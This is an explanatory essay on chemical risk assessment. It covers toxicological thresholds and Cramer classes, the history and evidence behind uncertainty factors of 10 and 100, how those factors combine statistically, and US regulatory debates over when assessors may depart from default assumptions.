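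The threshold therefore protects people only if assessors exclude these chemicals, which can be hard when a chemical is untested. A steroid has a recognisable structure. But Batke and colleagues identified accumulating chemicals from measurements of how long each one stays in the body, and untested chemicals often lack these measurements. Escher and colleagues call this a general unsolved problem of the method. Workshop participants also asked whether PFAS needed separate analysis as an accumulating group. Researchers disagree about whether accumulating chemicals must be excluded. A 2016 analysis by Leeman and colleagues put them within the method's scope, using different data and a different definition of accumulation.

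EFSA noted in 2012 that, even after the exclusions, up to 30 of the 730 carcinogens in the database, about 4%, would exceed the one-in-a-million cancer risk at the tier's limit of 0.15 micrograms a day. Boobis and colleagues object that seven of the 30 are dioxins and steroids, to which the straight-line calculation shouldn't apply. EFSA argued that the chance of meeting such a potent carcinogen is very small, because perhaps only one new substance in ten causes cancer. But that estimate is for new substances in general, and chemicals are placed in this tier because something about them already looks suspicious, so the 4% is the safer figure.

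For other kinds of harm, the most toxic 5% of a class have a margin smaller than the usual factor of 100, which already has to cover differences between animals and people, and between one person and another.

### Whether assessors agree on a chemical's class

Whether a threshold protects people also depends on the class an assessor picks. *Evaluating the consistency of judgments* (Firman, Boobis and colleagues, 2024) compared Cramer classifications of 3,337 substances, most of them found in food. Three expert panels, from the American flavour industry, EFSA and the United Nations' food and health agencies, had classified many of the same substances and agreed at least 97% of the time. However, the UN panel had typically taken its classes from the industry panel, so it's unsurprising that those two differed on only 4 of 1,969 substances.

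Software did worse when Firman and colleagues ran four computerised versions of the Cramer questions, each of which matched the three panels on only 69 to 72% of substances. Many of the mismatches were cautious, with the older versions putting Class II substances in Class III. One of Cramer's questions asks whether a substance is a common component of food. The program Toxtree answers it from a list of 104 substances, only 23 of which can ever reach that question, while experts recognised far more food components.

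More serious mistakes came from another question, which is meant to separate simple benzene compounds from complex ones. Because of an apparent bug, Toxtree treats every compound that reaches this question as simple. It put nearly all the affected substances in the study in Class I, including enzacamene, a sunscreen ingredient. Putting a Class III chemical in Class I raises its permitted exposure 20-fold.

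The experts also made mistakes. They often put natural amino acids such as L-cysteine, which the human body contains, in Class III, but put mixtures of the natural form and its mirror image in Class I. Cramer's question about normal constituents of the body covers both forms, so both belong in Class I.

Flavourings may be an unusually hard test. Batke and colleagues compared software classifications of 607 of Munro's chemicals with the original ones. Toxtree differed on 11% and a rival program on 7%. But Toxtree's developers had used Munro's data when they built it.

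All of these figures measure agreement, and two assessors can agree on the wrong class. Firman and colleagues deliberately didn't judge whether the rules are valid, though they call it scientifically questionable to rely on whether a substance is common in food or in the body, since some common substances are toxic. The main evidence for the rules' validity is still the 20-fold gap between the fifth percentiles of Class I and Class III.

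### The argument over Class II

Class II is the most problematic class. Of the substances that either the original or the revised version of Toxtree put there, only about 6% were put there by both.

The Class II threshold is the least reliable of the three because Munro and colleagues had only 28 chemicals in that class. In a random draw of 28 chemicals from a large class, the chance that none comes from the most toxic 5% is 0.95 to the power of 28, or about one in four. With 448 chemicals, as in Class III, the chance is practically zero. In 2012 EFSA decided to treat Class II chemicals as Class III, which lowered their limit from 9 micrograms per kilogram to 1.5.

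A sixfold cut matters a lot to makers of flavourings, since expert panels put 20 to 25% of the flavourings in Firman's study in Class II. It might also have led to animal tests on substances that people have eaten for centuries. EFSA has since restored the class, but later data have barely reduced the uncertainty in its threshold. Only 5 of Batke's 137 carcinogens were in Class II, and no more than seven of Builee and colleagues' 56 Class II chemicals had studies lasting about six months or longer.

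The revised Toxtree rules drop the questions about common foods and put more substances in Class II, mostly by moving them from Class III. That would make the Class II threshold, the weakest of the three, more important. Firman and colleagues found no published explanation of the changes.

### Industry links, mixtures and hormones

Campaigners have objected to who developed the method as well as to its numbers. In 2011 Pesticide Action Network Europe (PAN Europe) complained to the European Ombudsman about EFSA's working group on the threshold. According to *European Ombudsman condemns EFSA twice for mal administration*, published by EDC-Free Europe, a campaign in which PAN Europe is a partner, 10 of the group's 13 members had previously helped to promote the method, and the group had many links to industry. The Ombudsman found maladministration because EFSA had neither investigated PAN Europe's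 report thoroughly nor replied to it, and gave its views only after the Ombudsman opened an inquiry. The finding was about how EFSA handled the complaint, not whether the thresholds are too high.

Later research hasn't removed the suspicion, because industry was involved in most of it. Cefic sponsored the carcinogen project. Builee and her co-authors work for device makers, testing firms and consultancies. Firman's co-authors include employees of Dow and two flavour manufacturers, as well as scientists from American regulators. PAN Europe has also criticised the role of Boobis and of Moretto, another of Firman's co-authors, in a separate debate about pesticide mixtures. It says both have links to the International Life Sciences Institute, which it calls an industry lobby.

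Defenders can reply that the 35 experts at the 2021 workshop had not worked on the Cefic projects, and that outsiders can redo the calculations because Builee and colleagues published their database and Batke and colleagues published the values they used for each chemical. This is a reasonable answer to doubts about the arithmetic, but it helps less with doubts about earlier choices, such as which studies count as reliable or which tumours in rats are irrelevant to people.

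Another objection is that people take in many chemicals at once, while assessors usually compare them with the threshold one at a time. Suppose a child takes in ten Class III compounds, each at 1.2 micrograms per kilogram a day. Each passes on its own, but if they all harm the liver in the same way, the combined dose is 12 micrograms per kilogram a day, eight times the threshold. For compounds at the fifth percentile, whose NOAEL is 150 micrograms per kilogram a day, the margin would be about 12 instead of 100. EFSA tells assessors to add up the unidentified components of a single mixture, but this instruction doesn't cover the rest of the child's diet.

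PAN Europe has made this point mainly about pesticides, and EFSA's replies are also about pesticides. EFSA's *Chemical mixtures* describes a screening of 350 substances and 16 organs. For 70% of the organs, EFSA concluded that combined residues were unlikely to harm consumers and that no further assessment was necessary. EFSA has also studied the thyroid and the nervous system more closely, and PAN Europe's *EFSA's pilot studies on Cumulative Risk Assessment* quotes EFSA's conclusion that combined exposure stays below the level at which regulators would consider acting. EFSA could make these findings because pesticides come with toxicity studies. Its replies don't apply very well to chemicals that need a TTC, which lack such studies.

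On hormones, PAN Europe argues, again about pesticides, that laboratories have rarely run the most sensitive tests for hormone-related disease, which involve low, continuous doses at vulnerable stages of life. For some diseases, no test exists. If the studies behind the TTC have the same gaps, some of the NOAELs are too high, and adding more chemicals tested in the same way won't correct them.

Defenders can point out that the data include studies that could detect such effects. Builee and colleagues found that studies of reproduction and development supplied 29% of the values in Munro's database and 38% of those in their own. Excluding steroids also removes the most obvious hormonally active chemicals. Still, the experts at the 2021 workshop asked whether other hormone disruptors that cause cancer needed separate analysis.

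### The 2025 workshop and the threshold as a screen

An international workshop reviewed the method again in 2025. Sillé, Kopańska and colleagues (2026), who describe the workshop as their own, report in *AI redefine untargeted metabolomics* that it reaffirmed the existing values. Their account is short, and the full report was still in preparation in March 2026, so the reaffirmation carries less weight than a published analysis would.

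The participants discussed several new kinds of threshold. One would set separate limits for particular harms, such as damage to the nervous system or to a developing fetus. Another would give a range or a probability instead of a single cutoff. A third, the internal threshold, would apply to the concentration of a chemical in the blood. An internal threshold could help with chemicals that accumulate, because two chemicals eaten at the same daily dose can reach very different levels in the body. But using one requires an estimate of how quickly the body absorbs and clears the chemical, which an assessor may not have.

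The workshop also recommended a code of "Good TTC Practice". Assessors would document which kinds of chemicals a threshold covers, use current databases, agree on common exclusions and revise the thresholds regularly. Hormonally active substances are among the proposed exclusions, which partly matches PAN Europe's position.

Regulators mostly use the threshold to decide where not to spend effort. Sillé and colleagues report that Health Canada recently applied it to 237 substances and set aside about a third as low concern on that basis alone. The evidence supports this use fairly well, since an occasional mistake is unlikely to do much harm when exposures are low and the exclusions work.

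A threshold can also help when toxicity data are inconclusive. In EFSA's *Update of the risk assessment on emerging and novel brominated flame retardants*, a panel couldn't determine whether the flame retardant EH-TBB damages DNA. Limited data suggested that people in the UK got at most 1.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight a day from food. This was below the strictest threshold, 2.5 nanograms, so the panel concluded that harm was unlikely. That conclusion depends as much on the exposure estimate as on the threshold, and the estimate is based on few measurements of the compound in food.

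The threshold can't establish that a particular chemical is safe. Evidence on a specific substance or family can move a limit far in either direction, as two contaminants of medicines show. The general limit for mutagenic impurities in medicines is 1.5 micrograms a day. For nitrosamines, European regulators looked at the most potent members of the family and set a limit of 0.018 micrograms a day, about 80 times lower. Ethyl methanesulfonate, which damages DNA and causes cancer in rodents, turned up in 2007 in a batch of the HIV drug Viracept at more than 1,000 times the permitted level. Further experiments found a dose below which it caused no detectable mutations. Toxicologists divided that dose by more than 10,000 as a safety margin, and the limit still came out at 100 micrograms a day, 67 times the general one.

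## How uncertainty factors stand in for missing data

Once somebody has run an adequate animal study, an assessor no longer has to infer a chemical's toxicity from its structure. The assessor can take a dose from the study and divide it by a number for each thing the study left unsettled:

safe dose = study dose ÷ (factor 1 × factor 2 × factor 3 × …)

Assessors divide a dose from a study by uncertainty factors to get a daily exposure limit, which European agencies usually call an acceptable or tolerable daily intake and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls a reference dose. The study dose is normally the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest dose at which the experimenters saw no harm. If every dose in the study did harm, there is no NOAEL, and the assessor has to start from the lowest-observed-adverse-effect level (LOAEL), the lowest dose at which the experimenters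 saw harm.

EPA uses five uncertainty factors, which cover the steps from animals to people, from average people to sensitive ones, from a short study to a lifetime, from a LOAEL to a NOAEL, and from an incomplete set of studies to a full one. According to *The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells*, only the factors for sensitive people and for a missing NOAEL reduce the projected risk. The other three just convert one kind of dose into another. If people are ten times as sensitive as rats to a chemical, dividing the rat dose by 10 gives the equivalent human dose and adds no safety.

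### One compound, study by study

Suppose a cleaning chemical leaves residues in food, and the only evidence is a 90-day study in rats. The rats got 30, 90 or 270 milligrams per kilogram a day, and all three groups developed liver damage, so the lowest dose observed to cause harm (the LOAEL) is 30 milligrams per kilogram a day. Nobody has studied whether the chemical affects fertility or unborn young.

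The assessor applies a factor of 10 for differences between rats and people and another 10 for differences among people. EFSA's October 2026 guidance, by Bennekou and colleagues, also recommends a factor of 2 because the study was short and, in this case, 3 for the missing NOAEL because the doses were three times apart. It sets no standard factor for missing kinds of study, so the assessor has to choose and justify one, in this case 3. The product is 10 × 10 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 1,800, and the safe dose is 30 ÷ 1,800, or about 0.017 milligrams per kilogram a day.

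The manufacturer then pays for the missing studies one at a time:

| Evidence | Study dose (mg/kg a day) | Factors | Safe dose (mg/kg a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day study with harm at every dose | 30 | 10 × 10 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 1,800 | 0.017 |
| A reproduction study finds no harm at these doses | 30 | 10 × 10 × 2 × 3 = 600 | 0.05 |
| A new 90-day study with lower doses finds a NOAEL | 15 | 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 | 0.075 |
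| A two-year study finds a slightly lower NOAEL | 12 | 10 × 10 = 100 | 0.12 |

The permitted amount for a 70-kilogram adult rises from 1.2 to 8.4 milligrams a day, even though the study dose falls from 30 to 12. New studies can also lower the limit. If the two-year study had found a NOAEL of 3, the safe dose would have dropped from 0.075 to 0.03.

### Where the factor of 100 came from

In 1954, two FDA toxicologists, Lehman and Fitzhugh, proposed dividing by 100. Fitzhugh and three colleagues later discussed the choice in an oral history for FDA. One colleague, Woodard, thought that they "maybe got the figure first" and justified it afterwards, and Fitzhugh agreed that this was probably part of it. Another, Vos, remembered that 100 had seemed so extravagant that nobody could be wrong by more than that.

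They did have some data. Woodard recalled that a colleague had compared lethal doses in animals with some sort of human figure for about 300 chemicals, and had found that the two differed by a factor of about ten on average. They multiplied this by another ten, a round number, for safety. Food companies objected that the margin was often unreasonably large.

The UN's expert committee on food additives met in 1957 and adopted the factor of 100 in a report published in 1958. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) quotes the committee's view that this was an adequate margin "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary". The committee wanted it to cover differences between species, the small number of test animals compared with the human population, human diseases, errors in estimating how much people eat,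 and additives that might strengthen each other's effects.

By the early 1980s, toxicologists interpreted the factor of 100 as 10 for differences between animals and humans times 10 for differences between people. The UN's experts on pesticide residues considered combined effects in 1981 but did not change the method, because the possible combinations were endless and data on them were scarce. The factor therefore stayed at 100 while the number of its official purposes fell from five to two. This did not leave a larger margin for the remaining two, because nobody had calculated how much of the original 100 each purpose needed.

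Treating the factor of 100 as two factors of 10 made it easy to extend. By 1980, American agencies were dividing by 10 when they had good long-term data on people, by 100 when they had lifetime studies in animals, and by 1,000 when they had only shorter animal studies. The FDA used 2,000 if the shorter studies covered just one species.

### Splitting each ten

In 1993 the toxicologist Renwick proposed splitting each 10 again. One part would cover toxicokinetics, which is how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a chemical. The other would cover toxicodynamics, which is how strongly the tissues react to the chemical that reaches them. The International Programme on Chemical Safety, led by the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted a modified version in 1994:

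| Source of difference | Toxicokinetics | Toxicodynamics | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals to people | 4.0 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Person to person | 3.16 | 3.16 | 10 |

(3.16 is the square root of 10.)

The split lets an assessor replace one default with a measured value and keep the others. Suppose researchers find that the same dose of the cleaning chemical produces a concentration 1.6 times as high in human blood as in rat blood. The assessor puts 1.6 in place of 4.0, so the total factor is 1.6 × 2.5 × 10 = 40, and the safe dose rises from 0.12 to 0.3 milligrams per kilogram. If the ratio had been 8, the total factor would have been 200 and the safe dose 0.06.

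EFSA has used this approach for food additives such as phosphates, sulphites and silicon dioxide. For certain flame retardants that accumulate in the body, it directly compares the amounts inside animals and people, so it omits the factor of 4.0.

The evidence for the four numbers was thin. Martin and colleagues recount that Renwick set the person-to-person part for toxicokinetics, originally 4, by looking at how healthy adults handled one artificial sweetener and six drugs. For five of the seven, the standard deviation was at most 80% of the mean. If the values follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 80% puts the 99th percentile at about 2.9 times the mean, and Renwick rounded up to 4 because the studies were small. He conceded that the data could justify a 10 for animal-to-human toxicokinetics alone, but he chose values that multiply to 100 so that his scheme "would not require a cataclysmic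 re-evaluation" of every chemical.

### Comparing the factors with observed differences

Dourson and Stara (1983), in *Regulatory History and Experimental Support of Uncertainty (Safety) Factors*, checked the tens against published experiments. For person-to-person differences, they used 490 experiments on how steeply deaths among rats rose with the dose. They asked how far one would have to reduce a dose that kills half the rats so that it killed only the most sensitive 0.13%, which is three standard deviations from the middle. If the slope is the number of standard deviations gained with each tenfold increase in dose, then:

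reduction needed = 10^(3 ÷ slope)

The average slope was 7.8, which gives a 2.4-fold reduction. A slope of 3 gives exactly a 10-fold reduction, and about 92% of the slopes were steeper than 3, so a factor of 10 was enough for them.

This is indirect support at best, because laboratory rats resemble one another far more than people do. Dourson and Stara also cite a report that children's sensitivity to fluorine and nitrates varied sixfold, and that children and adults generally differed three- to fivefold. Multiplying these figures gives an 18- to 30-fold range in human sensitivity.

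For differences between species, they started from body size. Small animals process many chemicals faster for their weight, and doses often match better per unit of body surface than per kilogram. The correction is the cube root of the ratio of body weights:

- For a rat of 0.33 kilograms and a person of 70, it is about 6.
- For a mouse of 0.03 kilograms, it is about 13, which is already more than the default of 10.

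Direct comparisons varied much more. People were on average 12 times as sensitive as rats to a group of poisonous metals, but the ratios ranged from 2.5 to 152. The average ratio was 11 for single doses of six pesticides and 2.9 for repeated doses. A factor of 10 is therefore close to the average for acute poisoning and leaves little allowance for chemicals with much higher ratios.

Dourson and Stara suggested publishing a range instead of one limit. For a three-month mouse study with a NOAEL of 100 milligrams per kilogram, dividing by three uncertainty factors of 10 gives a safe dose of 0.10 milligrams per kilogram. Dividing instead by the average differences they had found (2.4 × 13.3 × 2.0) gives about 1.6 milligrams per kilogram, which is 16 times as high.

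Martin and colleagues gathered later comparisons, which don't support the idea that each factor of 10 is a worst case. For 37% of the 61 cancer drugs in one set, the dose that killed a tenth of the mice was more than 10 times the highest dose that patients could tolerate. The figure was 19% for rats and 3% for dogs. Cancer drugs are a poor sample, since patients are already ill, doctors usually inject the drugs, and the studies are short. But these drugs are among the few toxic chemicals that researchers have deliberately given to both animals and people.

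The evidence on person-to-person differences is also mostly about drugs. Renwick and Lazarus estimated that a factor of 10 would leave 162 people per million uncovered. Using a larger database, Hattis and colleagues estimated that a tenth of the dose that affects 5% of people would still affect about 8 in 100,000 for a typical chemical. For 95% of chemicals, the figure would be no higher than 2 or 3 in 1,000. A factor of 10 therefore falls short of the target Hattis had earlier proposed, fewer than 1 in 100,000, even for mostly healthy adults.

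### Short studies and missing studies

Toxicologists have better data on the factor for study length, because many chemicals have gone through both three-month and two-year studies. Dourson and Stara looked at 52 such comparisons. The harmful or harmless dose was on average about twice as high in the shorter study, and the ratio was below 10 in 96% of the comparisons. They still considered a default of 10 reasonable, but noted that it would usually make the limit several times too strict.

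Bennekou and colleagues recommend a factor of 2. They cite an analysis of 289 pesticide evaluations by Zarn and colleagues, in which the average ratio was 2.6 for mice, 2.5 for rats and 1.6 for dogs. Other analyses found averages between about 1 and 2.5.

A factor based on the average ratio doesn't protect against chemicals with higher ratios, and a quarter of the rat ratios in the pesticide analysis exceeded 5.1. The argument for the lower factor is that much of the difference comes from how toxicologists run the studies. Experimenters usually mix a fixed concentration of the chemical into the feed. Young rats eat a lot for their weight, so 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of feed gives them about 90 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day over three months, but only about 50 a day when averaged over two years. The two-year NOAEL can therefore look almost twice as strict even if the chemical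 hasn't become any more harmful over time.

The ratio also depends on the doses tested. A 2020 analysis found an average ratio of 1.6 when the short and long studies tested overlapping dose ranges, and 11.6 when they didn't. In a review of 2,200 rat studies on 436 pesticides, NOAELs were similar across studies lasting from 2 to 104 weeks.

Assessors can use the factor of 2 only if the shorter study is reliable and looks for the same kinds of harm as a lifetime study would. They shouldn't use it for a chemical that accumulates, because three months may be too short for the chemical to build up. For a 28-day study, they may use a factor of 6 if the study covered everything relevant. But such studies usually omit some examinations, so Bennekou and colleagues want assessors to decide case by case.

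When a study has no NOAEL, agencies have traditionally divided its LOAEL by 3 to 10. Bennekou and colleagues prefer to use a benchmark dose, which is the dose predicted to cause a small, specified effect by a curve fitted to all the results. If that isn't possible, assessors divide the LOAEL by the ratio between the study's neighbouring doses. They do this because when a study has both a NOAEL and a LOAEL, the two are normally neighbouring doses, so the ratio between them depends on how the experimenters spaced the doses. In studies with doses up to four times apart, that ratio averaged 2.6 to 2.8. The division gives the next lower dose that the experimenters would probably have tested, but that dose might still have been harmful. Bennekou and colleagues therefore advise against the method if a study had only one dose, or if the lowest dose already produced the maximum effect.

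They recommend no default factor for missing kinds of study, such as those on reproduction. They would rather assessors obtain the study, which is often feasible when a company wants approval for a product. For a contaminant it is rarely feasible, so assessors have to choose an extra factor by expert judgement.

### What happens when factors multiply

Critics often complain that multiplying cautious factors produces an absurdly cautious result. They are right if each factor really is cautious and the differences the factors account for are unrelated.

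Suppose that people are as sensitive as animals to the median chemical, but more than 10 times as sensitive to one chemical in twenty. Suppose also that the difference between average and sensitive people follows the same pattern, and that both ratios are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve.

A chemical normally needs a total factor of 100 only if it is unusual in both respects at once. The spreads of independent bell curves combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. On a logarithmic scale (base 10), each 95th percentile is 1 unit above the median, so the 95th percentile of the product is √(1² + 1²), or 1.41, units above its median, and 10^1.41 is about 26. A factor of 26 would therefore cover 95% of chemicals, and 100 covers about 99%.

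Multiplying uncertainty factors of 10 gives a larger total than is needed to cover 95% of chemicals, and the gap widens with each added factor. For three factors, the product is 1,000, but 54 would be enough. For four, the product is 10,000, but 100 would be enough.

Correlation changes this. A chemical that one particular liver enzyme breaks down may behave very differently in rats and people, because rats have a different version of the enzyme, and also differ widely from person to person, because some people have hardly any of it. If large differences tend to occur together in this way, more chemicals will need a large total factor. With a correlation of r between the two logarithms, the 95th percentile of the product is 10 to the power √(2 + 2r):

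| Correlation | 95th percentile of the product | Chemicals that a factor of 100 covers |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 10 | 99.95% |
| 0 | 26 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 54 | 97% |
| 1 | 100 | 95% |

If the two tenfold factors are perfectly correlated, multiplying them is exactly right. Most published calculations assume independence, and Martin and colleagues point out that researchers have done little to test that assumption. Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) also warn in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* that dependencies can greatly affect the total uncertainty.

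The assumption about the median matters even more. People are usually more sensitive than rats per kilogram of body weight because they are bigger, so a rat dose needs dividing by about 4 before accounting for anything unusual about the chemical. Gaylor and Kodell published a calculation of this kind in 2000, with medians of 1 and slightly wider spreads, and found a 95th percentile of 46. On those figures, 100 is more than enough for most chemicals, but a median of 1 leaves out the adjustment for body size.

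Martin and colleagues made this correction using data Schneider and colleagues published in 2005. The typical person-to-person ratio in those data was 3.8, so a typical chemical already needed a total factor of about 15 for a rat study. A factor of 100 covered 79 to 85% of chemicals tested in rats and 64 to 76% of those tested in mice, depending on how they corrected for body size. Across all the analyses they reviewed, the share of chemicals needing more than 100 ranged from under 5% to nearly 40%.

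Multiplying two factors of ten to get 100 isn't necessarily excessive, since these percentages show that neither ten is a worst case. The percentages don't mean that up to 40% of limits are hurting people, because many people take in much less than the limit, and some of the data come from lethal doses or cancer patients.

### Putting a probability on the limit

Nobody can tell from a fixed uncertainty factor how much protection it provides. Official definitions describe a safe dose as one "without appreciable risk", but regulators have never agreed on a number for "appreciable". Expert groups can therefore agree on the evidence and still disagree on the limit. *The Scientific Basis for Occupational Exposure Limits for Hydrogen Sulphide* compares three groups that relied on mostly the same studies and largely agreed on how to interpret them. Their workplace limits differed substantially because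 they applied different uncertainty factors.

WHO published a framework in 2014 that makes the level of protection explicit. It works roughly as follows:

1. Choose a target: how large an effect matters, what share of people may experience it, and how confident the assessor has to be.
2. Start from a benchmark dose in animals, with its margin of error.
3. Replace each fixed factor with a distribution that shows how much the true ratio varies among chemicals with data.
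4. Combine the distributions and find the dose that meets the target.

Take the cleaning chemical again, with a benchmark dose of 12 milligrams per kilogram from the two-year rat study. The target is that no more than 1% of people should show the effect. To keep the arithmetic short, ignore the error in the benchmark dose and use these invented figures:

- Body size calls for a factor of 4.
- Other differences between rats and people have a median of 1 and a 95th percentile of 3.
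- The ratio between an average person and the most sensitive 1% has a median of 10 and a 95th percentile of 40.

The median total factor is 4 × 1 × 10 = 40, so the best estimate of the dose that affects 1% of people is 0.3. Combining the spreads on a logarithmic scale, as before, gives a 95th percentile of about 235 for the total factor, so the assessor can be 95% confident that a dose of 0.05 affects no more than 1% of people. For the traditional limit of 0.12, that confidence is about 80%.

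A regulator may find 80% acceptable for mild liver changes but far too low for birth defects. The traditional method gives 0.12 for both unless someone adds an extra factor for severity.

The precision of probabilistic methods depends on their distributions, which come from the same limited data as the fixed factors. Martin and colleagues cite hypothetical case studies in which a different choice of distribution led to different conclusions. Sensitive groups can also form a second peak that a single bell curve misses. Benford and colleagues ask assessors to report whatever they couldn't quantify, since the calculated probability holds only if the assessors' assumptions about those things are right. They also want EFSA to quantify how much uncertainty its cautious assumptions cover. The 2026 guidance still only recommends investigating probabilistic methods and providing instructions for interpreting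 the results.

### Sensitive people and combined exposures

Other critics think the person-to-person factor of 10 is too small. Varshavsky, Rayasam and colleagues (2023), in *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility*, argue that it doesn't cover the real range of human responses. They recommend a larger default, plus separate factors for stage of life and for exposure to several chemicals or other stresses, such as poverty. Two co-authors work for groups that campaign on chemicals, the Natural Resources Defense Council and Pesticide Action Network. Another co-author is Hattis, whose data feature in many of the calculations above.

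The evidence is strongest for newborn babies and for people with unusual enzymes. One study of 44 drugs compared how long they stayed in the bodies of children and adults. Among premature babies in their first week, 70% took more than 3.2 times as long as the average adult to clear half of a drug. Up to the age of two months, about a quarter of full-term babies did. After that, none did. EFSA doesn't apply its ordinary limits to babies under 16 weeks, which removes part of the problem. (American pesticide law has a separate factor for children.)

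Genetic differences last a lifetime, and people seldom know about them. For chemicals that the body clears mainly through the liver enzyme CYP2D6, the toxicokinetic part of the factor would have to be as high as 52, instead of 3.16, to protect 99% of the people who have a poorly working form of the enzyme. For many other chemicals, a second route of breakdown compensates, so differences in enzymes overstate differences in dose.

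Illness and pregnancy can also leave people closer to harm before they are exposed to a chemical. Varshavsky and colleagues give the example of pregnancy, which makes the body less responsive to insulin. A chemical that slightly reduces insulin production might have no noticeable effect on most people but push some pregnant women into diabetes. If enough people are that close to developing a disease, even a very small dose could cause some additional cases, and no uncertainty factor would produce a dose with zero risk for the whole population.

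Martin and colleagues dispute the argument, made by defenders of the present system, that chemicals acting in different ways won't add up if each stays below its own safe dose. They reply that a safe dose hasn't been proven to have no effect. If 100 unrelated chemicals each affect 1 person in 10,000, together they affect about 1 in 100. Martin and colleagues found no experiment in mammals in which chemicals sharing a toxic effect behaved as independently as the defenders' argument requires. Adding up the doses, each weighted by potency, predicted the results better. They suggest building an extra margin into every limit until there are better data on people's total exposure.

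A fixed factor of 100 can be several times too large for most chemicals and still too small for a minority, and without data on a chemical nobody can tell which group it belongs to. Raising the factor would protect more people from the chemicals for which it is too small, but it would also impose unnecessarily strict limits on the rest.

Bennekou and colleagues keep the factor of 100 for now. They recommend an international review of its four parts as well as the total. Changing the factor would also affect untested chemicals, because the thresholds for the Cramer classes are also calculated by dividing by 100. With a factor of 200, for example, the Class III threshold would fall from 90 micrograms a day to 45.

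## What evidence is enough to leave a default

How well a default protects people depends on the evidence required to leave it. Dividing a study's dose by 100 as a precaution does little if a company can replace the 100 with a 5 by submitting one favourable experiment. But if no experiment could ever be good enough, the 100 becomes a fixed rule and nobody has a reason to pay for research. American regulators have argued for more than forty years about how much evidence to require, and much of the argument has taken place in reports by the National Research Council.

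### Why the council wanted defaults in writing

The Red Book, which the National Academies published in 1983, urged all federal agencies to adopt the same written defaults and to allow exceptions. If assessors choose their assumptions case by case, they can pick the ones that give a convenient answer, and even honest assessors will look as if they did. Written defaults also let companies predict what an agency will conclude, and they save the agency from arguing about the same general questions for every chemical. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had completed only seven rules in nine years and partly blamed such arguments. Critics replied that assessors would apply the defaults mechanically and ignore good evidence that didn't fit.

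How much room a default leaves for exceptions depends on its wording, and the National Academies compared two versions of one rule. Some chemicals give rats only benign tumours, which don't spread. Both OSHA and a group of several agencies assumed that such a chemical might cause cancer. The group would drop the assumption if it received "definitive evidence" that the chemical couldn't cause malignant tumours, and it didn't define "definitive". OSHA listed the least it would consider:

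- at least two well-conducted studies in each of two species of mammal, or equivalent evidence from more species
- dosing for the animals' full lifetimes
- tissue slides that OSHA could examine, with a diagnosis by a qualified pathologist
- proof that the tumours were of a type that never turns malignant, or that they were still benign and hadn't spread

A company reading the group's rule wouldn't know which studies to run. OSHA's rule specified the studies, but it excluded any kind of evidence OSHA hadn't foreseen, however good. It was also a binding regulation, so companies couldn't reopen the general question in each new case, as they could have with a recommendation.

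In November 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published online the default values it uses for new chemicals when a company hasn't documented details such as how much residue stays in its equipment before cleaning, according to AIHA's *Technical Guidance Summarizes Default Values in EPA Risk Assessments* (2025). A company can replace the residue default by measuring the residue. It is much harder to replace a default about biology, such as the assumption that a tumour in a rat predicts cancer in people, because nobody can observe the answer directly.

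### Caution against best estimates

By the early 1990s, EPA had written defaults but no clear rule for leaving them. For example, it assumed that cancer risk falls in a straight line to zero as the dose falls. It would drop that assumption for a chemical if it had "adequate evidence" of a different pattern. A new National Research Council committee reviewed this practice in 1994. According to the National Academies' *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment*, the members agreed that EPA needed principles for departing from defaults, but couldn't agree on the principles. Some thought scientists shouldn't recommend any, since the choice depends on how a society weighs lives against money. The committee printed essays by members who disagreed.

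Adam Finkel wrote the essay in favour of caution, the National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*. He wanted EPA to ask which models knowledgeable scientists found plausible, and to adopt the one that tended to give the highest risk estimates. EPA would leave that default only if a general consensus of scientists held that a different model was now the most cautious plausible one. That could happen because the default was no longer plausible or because a model with higher risk estimates had become plausible.

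Finkel compared the regulator to a traveller with a plane to catch, who would rather be ten minutes early than ten minutes late and so plans for a long queue. There was also a mathematical argument that even a regulator who only wants to be right on average needs an estimate that looks cautious. If the median estimate of a risk is one in a million, with a standard error of a factor of ten in either direction, the average of all the possibilities is about 14 in a million, because the high values pull it up. Finkel also observed that far more research money went into showing that risks were lower than assumed than into showing that they were higher. If EPA's starting estimate is too high, the research that people already want to fund will correct it.

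In the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*, Roger McClellan and Warner North accepted cautious defaults as a starting point but objected to using caution as a test for leaving them. They thought such a test would discourage research and keep risk estimates high. In their example, EPA's defaults put the upper estimate of the cancer risk from breathing air with one part per million of formaldehyde at 16 in 1,000. Measurements of how much formaldehyde reached the DNA in rats' tissues lowered the estimate to 2.8 in 1,000. Measurements in monkeys lowered it to 0.33 in 1,000, about a fiftieth of the original.

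The formaldehyde case doesn't settle the argument, though, because McClellan and North considered the new estimates far more plausible than the old one, and an advantage that large might well have satisfied Finkel too. The two sides differ more clearly when both models are credible. Finkel would keep the cautious one, while McClellan and North would show both estimates to the official in charge, who could override a cautious default but would have to label the decision as policy, not science. Their traveller wants to know that the drive normally takes 30 minutes and has less than a 5% chance of taking over an hour, and can then decide when to leave.

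This gives officials more information, but it also lets an official under pressure find a scientific estimate to support whichever limit is convenient. The council had wanted written defaults partly to prevent that. Wilson (1998), in *Default and Inference Options*, concluded that both positions were valid but incomplete, and that firm defaults set by policy and flexible ones set by scientific consensus each had a use.

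### "Clearly superior"

Under EPA's 2005 cancer guidelines, staff examined all the evidence first and used a default only to fill the remaining gaps. Before then, they had started with a default and asked whether the evidence justified leaving it.

In the National Academy of Sciences' *Science and Decisions* (2009), the council's next committee warned that this approach might force EPA to review thousands of papers for a single chemical and defend every general assumption again each time. Assessments were already slow. EPA had been working on the solvent trichloroethylene since the 1980s and still hadn't finished. One member also objected to treating data and defaults as opposites. Decades of data support most of the defaults, so a company with an unusual theory about one chemical should have to present evidence that outweighs all of those data.

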